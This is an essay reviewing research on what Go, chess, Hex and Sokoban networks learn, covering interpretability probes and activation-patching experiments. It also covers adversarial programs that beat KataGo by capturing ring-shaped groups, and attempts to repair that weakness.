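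In *Explaining AlphaGo*, Ling, Ma and colleagues (2019) tried to find out which stones ELF OpenGo's value network connects with a new move. They trained smaller networks to imitate its evaluations from only part of the board. They then traced which existing stones helped activate the same internal features as the new stone, both in these smaller networks and in the original. In one position, the method highlighted a black stone that, according to Go players, worked with the new one to escape from White.

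Players of four-dan strength also marked how strongly they thought each stone was connected with the move. The similarity between their markings and the method's was 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet they gave the method's results an average rating of 3.7 out of 5. Ling and colleagues don't report how a simple alternative, such as highlighting the nearest stones, would have scored. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the method found anything specific to ELF OpenGo.

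Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn*, studied KataGo's value network by removing stones and recording how its estimate changed. They expressed White's advantage as v = ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the estimated probability that White wins. An even position has v = 0. For a set of stones S, the interaction is

I(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} v(T),

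where v(T) is White's advantage when only the stones in T remain out of those under study. The formula isolates the part of the advantage that appears only when all the stones in S are present. Suppose that v is 0 without either of two white stones, 0.2 with only the first, 0.3 with only the second and 1.1 with both. The interaction is then 1.1 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0 = 0.6. Two stones that together give a group its second eye might produce a result like this.

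Zhou and colleagues also defined a second kind of interaction, which takes effect when at least one of the stones is present. To keep the calculation manageable, they chose ten stones in each position, five of each colour, which gave 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, and left the other stones in place. In 50 positions from games that KataGo played against itself, more than 90 per cent of the interactions were small, and the rest closely reproduced the network's estimates. This would suggest that KataGo's judgement depends on a limited number of combinations of stones, as a player's judgement of shape does.

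But the method was designed to produce a short list. It chooses a way of dividing the estimate between the two kinds of interaction that keeps their total size small. It also allows each estimate to shift by up to 0.38 to remove what Zhou and colleagues regard as noise. In an even position, a shift that large raises White's chances from 50 to 59 per cent. So some of the simplicity may come from the analysis rather than from KataGo.

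The method still left between 100 and 250 interactions per position, too many to teach anyone. With guidance from professional players, Zhou and colleagues selected 50 combinations of stones and calculated how much each contributed to White's advantage. The contribution of a combination T is

φ(T) = Σ_{S⊇T} (|T|/|S|) · [I_and(S) + I_or(S)],

where I_and and I_or are the two kinds of interaction. A combination of three stones therefore receives three fifths of the effect of any five-stone interaction that includes it.

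Some results made sense to the professionals. In one position, adding a particular white stone to a combination lowered its value, and they agreed that the stone was a wasted move. Other results puzzled them. In the same game, one combination of three stones had a value of 1.00, in White's favour, but replacing one of the stones changed the value to −1.15, in Black's favour.

Zhou and colleagues present such cases as possible new insights into Go, but the cases could also be side effects of removing stones. KataGo learned from real games, in which both sides have about the same number of stones, and Zhou and colleagues found that its estimates behave differently when one side has far more. The professionals were also co-authors, and they explained results they had already seen. If they had predicted the values first, their agreement would be better evidence that KataGo and human players recognise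 the same shapes.

The sparse autoencoder is a newer way to search without labels. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a two-layer network that takes in another network's activations and learns to reproduce them. It is trained so that only a few units are active at a time, so each unit tends to respond to something specific. In language models, researchers have found units that respond to Rwanda, neuroscience and sadness, though not every unit corresponds to something people would call a concept.

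*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the method to a program that plays a small game where it must work out from feedback which shapes belong in which buckets. Some units corresponded to particular actions under a particular rule. But the game had only two possible rules, and the researchers knew both in advance. A search of recent preprints found no similar study of a Go network, so the older work on ELF OpenGo and KataGo is still the most direct evidence of this kind for Go.

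## Do the networks use those concepts to choose their moves?

Even if a concept can be read from a network's activations, the program's moves may not depend on it. The question is harder to answer for AlphaGo Zero, because its final choice of move comes from a tree search.

### What the network and the search each contribute

AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. By the usual Elo formula, the raw network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Nobody could check this with real matches, but it indicates roughly how much the program gains by looking ahead.

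The raw network is still a strong player. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaGo Fan, which also used search, a rating of 3,144. That is 89 points above the raw network, which should therefore win about three in eight games against AlphaGo Fan.

Training changes only the network's parameters, so anything AlphaGo Zero learned about ladders must be stored in the network. But the network may not encode whether a ladder works. It might only give a high probability to the next move of any chase, while the search plays out the sequence to determine whether the chase succeeds.

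The search can't do this without the network. In the ladder from D4 described earlier, a black stone on Q16 makes no difference until the forty-fifth move. If the search tried just two moves at each of the 44 steps before that, it would have to follow 2⁴⁴ lines, or about 18 trillion. With 1,600 simulations, it can reach the end only if the network puts nearly all its probability on the forced moves.

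If concepts are abilities, it is enough that the complete program plays the ladder correctly, whether the network or the search works it out. The difference matters if concepts are representations. The search stores an average value for Black's move to E4, which should be low if the ladder works. But it stores the same kind of number for every move, whatever makes the move good or bad, so this is hardly a representation of ladders.

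The network learns to reproduce the search's move probabilities, so we might expect a skill to appear in the search before it appears in the network. Researchers have tested this in another board game.

### Recognising and using patterns in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and the first to build a chain between their own two edges of the board wins. There are no captures or draws. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied 21 versions of an AlphaZero-style program, taken from different stages of its training. The researcher Andy Jones had trained the program on a 9-by-9 board.

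They chose nine concepts that people teach to new players. The simplest is the bridge, in which two pieces of one colour have two empty cells between them, and filling either cell would connect them. If the opponent takes one, the player takes the other, so the opponent can't separate the pieces. The other concepts include larger patterns of this kind, patterns that connect a piece to an edge, and two sorts of ladder. Two "negative" concepts cover cells where a player shouldn't play. One is the dead cell, which can't affect the result, whoever fills it.

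Lovering and colleagues tested whether the network represented each concept and whether the program used it. To test representation, they fitted a linear probe to each layer, using 2,500 artificial boards per concept. The boards without the concept had the same pieces as those with it, but the pattern's pieces were scattered. They also shuffled the cells of all the boards in one fixed way, fitted new probes to the network's activations for the shuffled boards, and subtracted the new probes' accuracy from the original probes' accuracy. A shuffled board holds as much information as the original, but its patterns mean nothing in Hex.

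The second test used 100 boards per concept, on which the program had to use the concept to win. In the bridge test, the bridge spans the only gap in Black's chain, and White would complete its own chain by breaking through there. White plays in one of the bridge's two empty cells, and Black must answer in the other or lose.

By the end of training, the program could use all the positive concepts to win, and the probes could detect them in the network. The probes did best in the last layers when a pattern was already connected to the edges, so that using it would decide the game, and in the middle layers when it wasn't yet connected. Lovering and colleagues suggest this may be because the last layers are closer to the choice of a move, or because patterns that decide the game involve more of the board and so take more layers to recognise.

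The program began to improve on the behavioural tests about halfway through training. With search, it passed them earlier than the raw policy did. Its behaviour also generally improved before the probes' accuracy did. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search finds how to use a concept, and that the network learns this from the search as it is trained to match it.

The comparison between the search and the raw policy is better evidence for this conclusion than the comparison with the probes, because the search and the policy were scored on the same test. Both kinds of test used a threshold of 5 per cent improvement, but that may not mean the same for a probe as for winning a position. The ladder patterns were also an exception, because probes could detect them easily. They occur along the edges, so there are fewer places they can be.

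The Hex network had less built-in help than AlphaGo Zero. It received the board as a plain list of cells and had to learn which ones were neighbours. Lovering and colleagues found that it learned this at around the same time as the concepts. By the fifteenth of twenty checkpoints, the cells it represented most similarly were nearly always real neighbours.

The program did worse on the negative concepts. Even at the end of training, it made useless moves in a quarter of the tests. It may often fail to recognise a dead cell, and the probes were less accurate for these concepts. Another possible explanation is that training rewarded the program only for winning. A wasted move doesn't change the result once the game is decided, though a person who understands dead cells avoids them even then.

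Lovering and colleagues use the phrase "partial mastery" for what experts had reported about similar programs in Go and chess, such as ELF OpenGo's trouble with ladders. They don't apply it to the Hex program, though that program's results with negative concepts would fit.

They also point out that a program could treat all their positive tests as cues to interrupt an opponent who is about to complete a chain. It might then need little grasp of the individual patterns, although its scores did differ somewhat between them. They didn't test whether the program misuses a concept on the same boards where its network fails to recognise it. An experimenter has to change a representation to find out whether it affects the choice of a move.

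### A rook move that hasn't happened yet

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, did this with Leela Chess Zero, an open chess engine similar to AlphaZero. They switched off its search and studied only the policy network. This version of the network learned from the search results of an earlier Leela model rather than from its own games, but its training data still came from self-play, not human games.

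In one of their puzzles, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, something about the rook move should affect its choice of the knight move. The experiment has four steps:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability of the knight move.
2. Run it on a board that differs only on h6, a change that makes the network much less inclined to play the knight move, and record its activations.
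3. Run it on the original puzzle again, but in one layer replace the activations for a single square with those from step 2.
4. Let the remaining layers finish and see how far the probability of the knight move has fallen.

The experimenter can do this because the network keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. In the early layers, replacing the activations for h6 has the largest effect, as expected, because the two boards differ there. In the last layers, the largest effect comes from g6, where the knight lands. But in the middle layers it comes from h4, which the rook will reach only on White's next turn.

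Jenner and colleagues repeated this for about 22,500 puzzles and measured the change in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct first move. In layer 10, they replaced the activations for the square where the third move lands (the player's second move, after the opponent's reply). This lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle among the other 61 squares, excluding those where the first move landed or the boards differed. It averaged only 0.55, which would reduce 50 per cent to about 37 per cent.

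Jenner and colleagues then looked for the part of the network that carries this information to the first move's square. The network has 360 attention heads, components that pass information between squares. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, which determine how much information every square receives from every other. In one head in layer 12, they set to zero the single weight that lets the first move's square receive information from the third move's square. In more than 10 per cent of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

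Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the third move. Some connect squares a knight's move apart, and others connect squares a bishop's or rook's move apart. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, Jenner and colleagues blocked the information that left the move's destination square through the heads for the piece that had moved there. The log odds of the first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking information from a random square, made little difference. A probe could also predict the third move's destination square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for an untrained network.

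This is much better evidence than a probe alone that the network uses what it represents, but it concerns future moves rather than a named concept such as a fork or a pin. Jenner and colleagues also selected the positions to favour look-ahead, keeping only puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. They then chose changes to the board that affected Leela much more than the weaker network. In 83 per cent of these puzzles, the opponent replies on the square where the first move landed, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

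Strangely, the square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. A person who looks ahead has to think about the reply, since the third move may depend on it. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be obvious. They also point out that hiding the opponent's best reply wouldn't make the first move look worse.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network showed effects from the fifth and seventh moves of a puzzle, which are the player's third and fourth. The fifth move had a strong effect when the opponent's two replies both landed where the player had just moved, as in two successive sacrifices. It had hardly any effect when it landed on the same square as the opponent's preceding reply, as in a recapture. For the seventh move, probes did only a little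 better on this network than on an untrained one.

Cruz also studied two lines of play together, whereas the earlier work had followed only one at a time. He took 609 puzzles in which the network did not clearly favor either of two good first moves, and replaced the activations for the square of the third move in one line. This often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. Its choice therefore depends on later moves in both lines, which is closer to comparing alternatives than the behavior Jenner and colleagues could show.

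The opponent's replies again had no significant direct effect when they landed on a square of their own, though probes could detect the replies. Cruz found that the layer-12 head responded to certain patterns of squares wherever they occurred in a line of play, which suggests a method the network can reuse. But he says he can't tell whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. A network that matches patterns could learn that a sacrifice on one square often works when a rook can reach another, and so pass information between the two squares.

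### When Leela finds the solution and plays something else

Even if the network looks ahead, the result may not decide its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) found thousands of puzzles in which Leela's middle layers favoured the correct move but its final output did not.

To see which moves the network favoured at each layer, the researchers removed the contributions of all later layers and converted the activations into move probabilities in the usual way. The resulting players got stronger with depth, but unevenly. In a tournament between them, the rating rose only from 993 after layer 5 to 1,117 after layer 11, while the complete network reached 2,268.

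Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if an earlier layer solves it but the network's output doesn't. Among difficult puzzles selected with Jenner and colleagues' method, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the network could play the rest of the solution after being given the correct first move. This makes it less likely that the earlier layer found that move by chance.

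Of these puzzles, 87.3 per cent involve a sacrifice. In 68.3 per cent, the network plays a quiet move instead. Yet in 97 per cent of the puzzles, its value output is higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it plays.

The mechanism for looking ahead still works on forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on them, the square of the third move again had an unusually large effect, and probes could predict that move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles. In one puzzle with checkmate on the second turn, cutting the connection in layer 12 reduced the correct move's probability from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent, so the network was using the future move, but not enough to play the correct move.

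Sandmann and colleagues blame a learned preference for safe play. They measured each layer's preference for a concept c, such as king safety, by

Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(s′) − c(s)],

where π(m) is the probability of move m at that layer, s is the current position and s′ is the position after the move. Suppose a layer gives 70 per cent to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 30 per cent to one that reduces it by 10. Then Δc is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11. Stockfish's formulas supplied the values of c. The late layers cared less about making threats and more about avoiding them.

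The researchers then pushed the activations just before the last layer in a direction that reduced the preference for avoiding threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate collection of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6 to about 92.4 per cent, a larger gain than random directions produced.

The result shows that a shift towards aggression can reverse the network's choice, but it's weaker evidence that a preference for safety had suppressed the solution. With the same shift, the network also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Chess puzzles reward aggression, so making the network more aggressive should help even where there was no solution to recover. The result also doesn't show that the network represents threats as such. Sandmann and colleagues chose the direction of the shift by calculating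 which change in the activations would alter the preferences in the output, so they didn't need to find a representation of threats.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* uses new positions to confirm the earlier claim that the network looks ahead, but it also shows that look-ahead is only one influence on the move. Jenner and colleagues had studied only puzzles that the network got right, so they couldn't have seen how often other influences outweigh look-ahead.

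The search usually corrects the mistake. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in Leela's training on the forgotten puzzles, it visited the correct move most often in 99.4 per cent of them. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the solution. The complete engine also solves the puzzles given enough search time, although the last layer's preference slows it down.

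### A fork in a network that learned from people

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) reports an experiment on a named chess concept in Maia-3. Maia-3 learned to imitate human players of different strengths, so it isn't self-taught.

Maia-3 takes a rating as part of its input, so a researcher can make it play like a beginner or an expert without changing its parameters. Litman removed each of its 128 attention heads in turn and measured how much the score of a fork changed. In this study, a fork is a move that attacks the king and the queen at once. As the rating rose from 700 to 2,500, the average depth of the heads that mattered increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks with other pieces.

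Part of this shift is unrelated to forks, because blunders also depended on heads 0.2 to 0.3 layers deeper. But two heads in the later layers became much more important for knight forks in particular, accounting for 30 per cent of the total effect at the highest rating. So the parts of a network that matter for a concept can change with the conditions, and a test under one set of conditions may miss some of them.

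### How Sokoban networks store and build a plan

Researchers have explained more about how a network looks ahead in Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a wrong push may make the puzzle unsolvable. The networks in these studies learned by trial and error and have no separate tree search, so any planning must happen inside them. They process the board several times before each move and carry their activations over to the next move.

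Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, fitted probes for two concepts on each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Together, the predictions for all the squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait for five steps before moving.

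To test whether the network followed these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In 25 levels the player had to choose a route for itself, and in another 25 it had to choose one for a box. They rotated and reflected these to get 200 of each kind. The network normally took the short route. The researchers then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction where the long route began. The table shows how often the network solved the level by the long route, with random patterns for comparison.

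| Route and pattern added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, probe's pattern | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random pattern | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe's pattern | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random pattern | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This test is more demanding than the one in chess because Bush and colleagues specified a different plan, which the network usually carried out, while Jenner and colleagues made the correct move less likely. The results for random patterns varied widely, but the difference is still clear for the player's route and for the box's route in the third layer. During training, the network also began to benefit from extra time at about the point when the probes could first read its plans.

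In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plan in a similar network without probes. The network has 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square. In many of them, a high number on a square means that a box there will move in a certain direction. They identified 59 channels that hold parts of the plan. When they erased what these channels had stored from the previous step, the network's success rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while doing so to 37 randomly chosen plan channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

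Taufeeque and colleagues also worked out how the network builds a plan. It starts routes from the boxes and from the targets, and its filters extend them one square at a time. Where a route meets a wall, negative numbers spread back along it and erase it, so another can take its place. If two routes compete for the same box, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other. They found the same kinds of filters in four more networks trained from different random starts.

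The researchers used this explanation to get the network to solve a 40-by-40 level, though it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. They did this by making the filters that extend routes 1.4 times as strong. A network that had only memorised routes on small boards couldn't have solved the larger level.

Their results also show why a probe can mislead. The earlier Sokoban probes had given weight both to channels that encoded the plan and to channels that merely correlated with it. Taufeeque and colleagues redirected the player in 53.2 per cent of attempts by changing the channels for its own movements, but in only 20.7 per cent by using a probe's pattern. For box movements, the success rates were much closer, at 86.3 and 82.5 per cent.

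### What researchers have shown for Go

AlphaGo Zero's ratings are direct evidence of how much its network and its search each contribute in Go. The finding that concepts appear in the search before they appear in the network comes from Hex, though it would make sense in Go too, because AlphaGo Zero's network is also trained to match its search. The experiments on look-ahead and planning all used chess or Sokoban networks.

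The studies of Go networks by Tomlin and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues don't fill this gap, because neither changed the activations directly. The 2023 analysis of Leela Zero comes closer, reporting that a small number of the network's components are causally responsible for how it evaluates ladders. This is the right kind of evidence for a Go concept, but it covers only one tactical pattern in one network. The analysis also compared the predictions of different layers, but according to Sandmann and colleagues it measured only how far those predictions diverged. That leaves open whether the right move sometimes appears in a Go network's earlier layers and is replaced in later ones, as happens in Leela's chess network.

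The chess result may not carry over to Go, because the networks pass information around the board differently. In Leela's chess network, any square can receive information from any other in a single layer. AlphaGo Zero's filters pass information between neighboring points, as the Sokoban network's do. A Go network could perhaps follow a ladder the way the Sokoban network extends a route, and forty blocks of layers would be enough for information to cross the board. But following a ladder also involves the opponent's replies, and the chess experiments found little direct effect from those.

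Influence would be harder to test than a ladder because a stone that gives Black influence may also threaten a group or protect a corner.

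## What do the programs' failures show about what they learned?

A student who has memorised joseki without understanding them makes mistakes when the position changes. Strong Go programs also play far below their usual level in some positions. Researchers have closely studied two kinds: ladders, and large groups that form a ring.

### Ladders in training

Beginners often learn the ladder before any other tactic, but AlphaGo Zero learned it late. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, tracked the same difficulty as Facebook's replication trained. They collected 100 games with ladders that an earlier version of the program had played on a server for Go programs. From each game they took the position in which the ladder was decisive and added its rotations and reflections, for a total of 800 positions. They measured how often the program played a wrong move in these positions at different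 stages of its main training run.

The program's error rate in ladders rose and fell throughout training. Tian and colleagues twice reduced the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters. Ladder play generally improved while the learning rate stayed fixed, got worse after a reduction and then recovered. By contrast, the program's agreement with professionals' moves had levelled off at about 46 per cent after 125,000 of the 1.5 million training steps. The program still made ladder mistakes late in training, and raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations per move generally helped but didn't eliminate them.

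The test positions were deliberately difficult, so we can't infer from them how often the program misplays a ladder in an ordinary game. The weakness also did it little harm against people. An early version won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players, although its estimate of its chances of winning sometimes dropped suddenly. Tian and colleagues attribute these drops to weaknesses such as its handling of ladders, but the professionals couldn't keep the advantage they gained.

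Facebook AI (2019) wrote that the program "never fully masters the concept" of ladders, and that human players commonly look 30 or more moves ahead.

People can follow a ladder's diagonal by eye, but a convolutional network has to learn some equivalent. ELF OpenGo's twenty blocks of layers are more than enough to connect D4 with Q16, but the network also has to work out what happens along the diagonal between them. One layer would have to register that a chase is heading up and to the right, and each later layer would have to move that signal one point further until it met a stone or the edge. Because every layer has its own filters, the network would have to learn this step again for each layer. This is easier for the Sokoban network that extends routes across the board, because it runs the same layers repeatedly.

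Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks lack the right inductive bias for ladders (a built-in tendency towards the kind of solution that works) and memorise particular situations instead. They didn't test this. The swings in training would fit memorisation, but the program's overall strength also varied a good deal during the run, so the swings may not be specific to ladders.

Search doesn't easily make up for the network's weakness with ladders. Suppose that at each step of the ladder the search spends 90 per cent of its visits on the forced move. After 44 moves, 0.9⁴⁴ or about 1 per cent of the visits remain, so about 15 of 1,600 simulations reach the point where the stone on Q16 matters. If the share is 80 per cent, the expected number is 0.09, so most searches never get there. Running 6,400 simulations raises both figures only fourfold. The network could learn to concentrate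 on the forced moves, but it learns from the search, which needs a network that already does this. That may be another reason why programs learn to read ladders late.

A separate procedure reads ladders for KataGo and gives the network the answer, so the program's skill with them is not a rediscovery. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that a remedy like this works only for a weakness somebody already knows about.

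### An opponent trained only to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues went looking for weaknesses in KataGo that nobody knew how to exploit. They trained a second program, the adversary, by nearly the same method that KataGo uses, but with three changes:

- The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself.
- It learned only from its own moves, since its purpose was to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
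- Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to its parameters.

The adversary started from random play, so against a strong opponent it would have lost every game and learned little. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against an early version of KataGo. As it started to win, they moved on to stronger versions and then let KataGo search more.

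The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. It left a few stones in KataGo's territory and got KataGo's raw network to pass. Tromp-Taylor scoring counts such stones as alive, so KataGo lost the territory. After its last move, KataGo predicted on average that it would win by about 134 points, but it lost by 86. Wang and colleagues then stopped this attack completely by prohibiting KataGo from passing too early, and they trained a new adversary.

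The second adversary beat KataGo by capturing a large ring-shaped group. It used 600 simulations per move, and its training took about 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's. The table shows its results against the strongest KataGo network of the time, without the rule against early passing.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw network) | 1,000 | 100% |
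| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is stronger than any human when it runs more than 128 simulations per move. Running ten million simulations takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

The adversary plays Go at a beginner's level. It ranked at about 17 kyu on a public server and lost to one of the researchers, a Go novice. It beats KataGo by leading the program into one particular kind of mistake.

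In a game that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, the adversary played White, and played so badly that KataGo, as Black, estimated its own chance of winning at above 90 per cent before move 10. From move 20, White built a small group that looked dead. Black surrounded it with stones that joined up in a ring, and White then spent more than 100 moves surrounding the ring from outside. Black could have saved the ring with simple moves that Wang and colleagues think a player with only a few months' experience might find. It didn't, and the ring was lost after move 189.

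KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of such a game, and often does not fall until one move before the capture.

### Other programs and a human attacker

Without further training, the same adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs, and the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's replies rather than its actual opponents'.

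Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, then learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team, which was then the strongest program on a public server, and beat it even after giving it extra stones at the start. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 simulations per move. Other players have repeated the attack on several programs, including ELF OpenGo. According to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), the positions used in the attack rarely occur in human games, but a simple strategy reliably produces them.

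Pelrine's wins show that the weakness is general enough for a person to understand and use. They rule out the possibility that the adversary had only found a freak arrangement of stones that one network misplays.

Nobody outside DeepMind can repeat the test on AlphaGo Zero. Wang and colleagues cite a similar experiment by other researchers on an AlphaZero replica. The attacker won 90 per cent of games against the network alone and 65 per cent when the program used 800 simulations. DeepMind's method can therefore produce a program with exploitable weaknesses, but this doesn't show whether AlphaGo Zero would misjudge a ring.

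### What goes wrong with a ring

Wu suspects that KataGo's network counts the same liberties more than once. Information about a chain has to travel from stone to stone through the network's layers, and the network may add up liberties along the way. In a row of stones with ten liberties, the count would stop at ten when it reached the end. A ring with ten liberties has no end, so the count might go around again and reach twenty, which would make the group look safe.

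This can't be quite right if taken literally, because KataGo also receives liberty counts as input. But the network still has to work out other things for itself, such as how many liberties several loosely connected chains will have after a few more moves, and it may miscount there.

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the error by comparing pairs of nearly identical positions. In one pair, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring. This didn't change the best moves, the liberties or the life or death of any group, and it altered the score by at most one point, but KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. The group was dead in both positions, which suggests that the network can recognise a group like this as dead as long as it doesn't form a ring.

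The two positions produced similar activations in the network up to layer 25. In layer 26, a few of the 256 channels differed strongly across the whole board. The same channels differed strongly in two other pairs of positions, but not in a control pair where the ring was already broken in both. They also differed between the original network and a later one that had trained on rings. This links the channels to the error, but Wang and colleagues didn't change the activations to see whether KataGo's judgement would improve.

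They also tested whether more search would correct the mistake. In ten lost games against an earlier version of the adversary, they found the last position in which KataGo could still have won. With its original 1,600 simulations, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten. With 500,000, it chose a winning move in eight. The fully trained adversary creates positions that require deeper search. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games it had won against KataGo with a million simulations per move and gave KataGo a billion. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

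### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo began training on ring positions. Wu spent hours choosing them, including contrasting examples where the same group had different numbers of liberties or eyes. Only 0.08 per cent of self-play games started from these positions, but within months the original adversary won just 6 per cent of its games against the raw network. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of its games against KataGo using 4,096 simulations, still by capturing rings.

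In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries against three kinds of program to test whether longer training of this kind, or a different defence, would withstand them.

| Program | Simulations per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2024, after 17 months of training on ring positions | 4,096 | 75% |
| The same | 65,536 | 56% |
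| KataGo, after nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% |
| The same | 65,536 | 42% |
| A program with a vision transformer in place of convolution | 65,536 | 78% |

By 2024, KataGo's developer had added more positions, including some that other players had found. These made up a few tenths of a per cent of the starting positions. The network no longer lost to the original adversary, but a new adversary beat it with a larger, oblong ring after about 9 per cent as much training as KataGo had received.

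For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues took the network that the original adversary had beaten and trained it against that adversary. They then trained the adversary against the improved network, and repeated this nine times. In each round, 18 per cent of the network's training games were against the current adversary. The final network lost only a few per cent of its games to the earlier adversaries, but often lost to the latest one. It was also weaker in general, losing 66 per cent of its games to the network they had started from.

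Another new adversary, which had no contact with the intermediate versions, won 81 per cent of games against the final network at 512 simulations but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The nine rounds had therefore helped, especially when the program could search.

The third defence tested the explanation that convolution causes the error because it passes information only between neighbouring points. A vision transformer can connect any two points in a single layer, as Leela's chess network does, so it might avoid the error. Tseng and colleagues trained one entirely through self-play. With 32,768 simulations per move, it played at about the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals. A new adversary still beat it by capturing rings. Even the original adversary, trained against KataGo, won 2.5 per cent of games against the transformer at 512 simulations.

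So convolution isn't necessary for the error. This weakens a version of Wu's explanation, in which convolution leads the network to evaluate groups by a local method that fails on large rings. A transformer could still learn to double count, so the result isn't evidence against double counting itself. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the more likely cause. A program that plays only against opponents with its own habits may never encounter an attack on a ring, so its training would do little to teach it how to defend one.

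KataGo has a remaining weakness besides rings. Tseng and colleagues found an adversary that gets KataGo to give away two stones. If KataGo is Black, White captures them, and Black needs to recapture one stone but can't, because the rules forbid recreating an earlier position. One of White's dead groups then comes back to life. KataGo's input marks the moves this rule forbids, yet the adversary won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 simulations. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

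The newest KataGo network in these experiments dates from May 2024. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no comparable test of a later network, so we don't know whether KataGo still has the weakness.

### From a failure to a missing concept

A sceptic could argue that KataGo never had the concept of a living group, only a set of responses that usually agree with it. A surrounded group, including a ring, is alive if the opponent can't capture it. Anyone who has that concept, the sceptic would say, can see that a ring is in danger when it lacks two eyes and is running out of liberties. KataGo misjudges such rings even with a large amount of search.

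A systematic error doesn't always show that a concept is missing. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even after we measure them. Nobody concludes that we lack the concept of length. But we can use a ruler to correct our judgment. KataGo's closest equivalent to a ruler is its search, and in the hardest positions a billion simulations didn't correct the network's error.

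Someone who has lost one large ring of stones will watch out for the next, but KataGo's parameters stay fixed, so it can lose the same way repeatedly. This difference is real, but it concerns memory more than concepts. The comparison is also unfair to KataGo in one respect, because the adversary practised against a copy that never changed. Nobody has tried this on a professional, and we don't know what such an adversary would find if the professional forgot every game.

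Still, strong players don't make mistakes like these. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur can defend against their attacks almost every time. Against a ring attack, the defender only has to capture the stones inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

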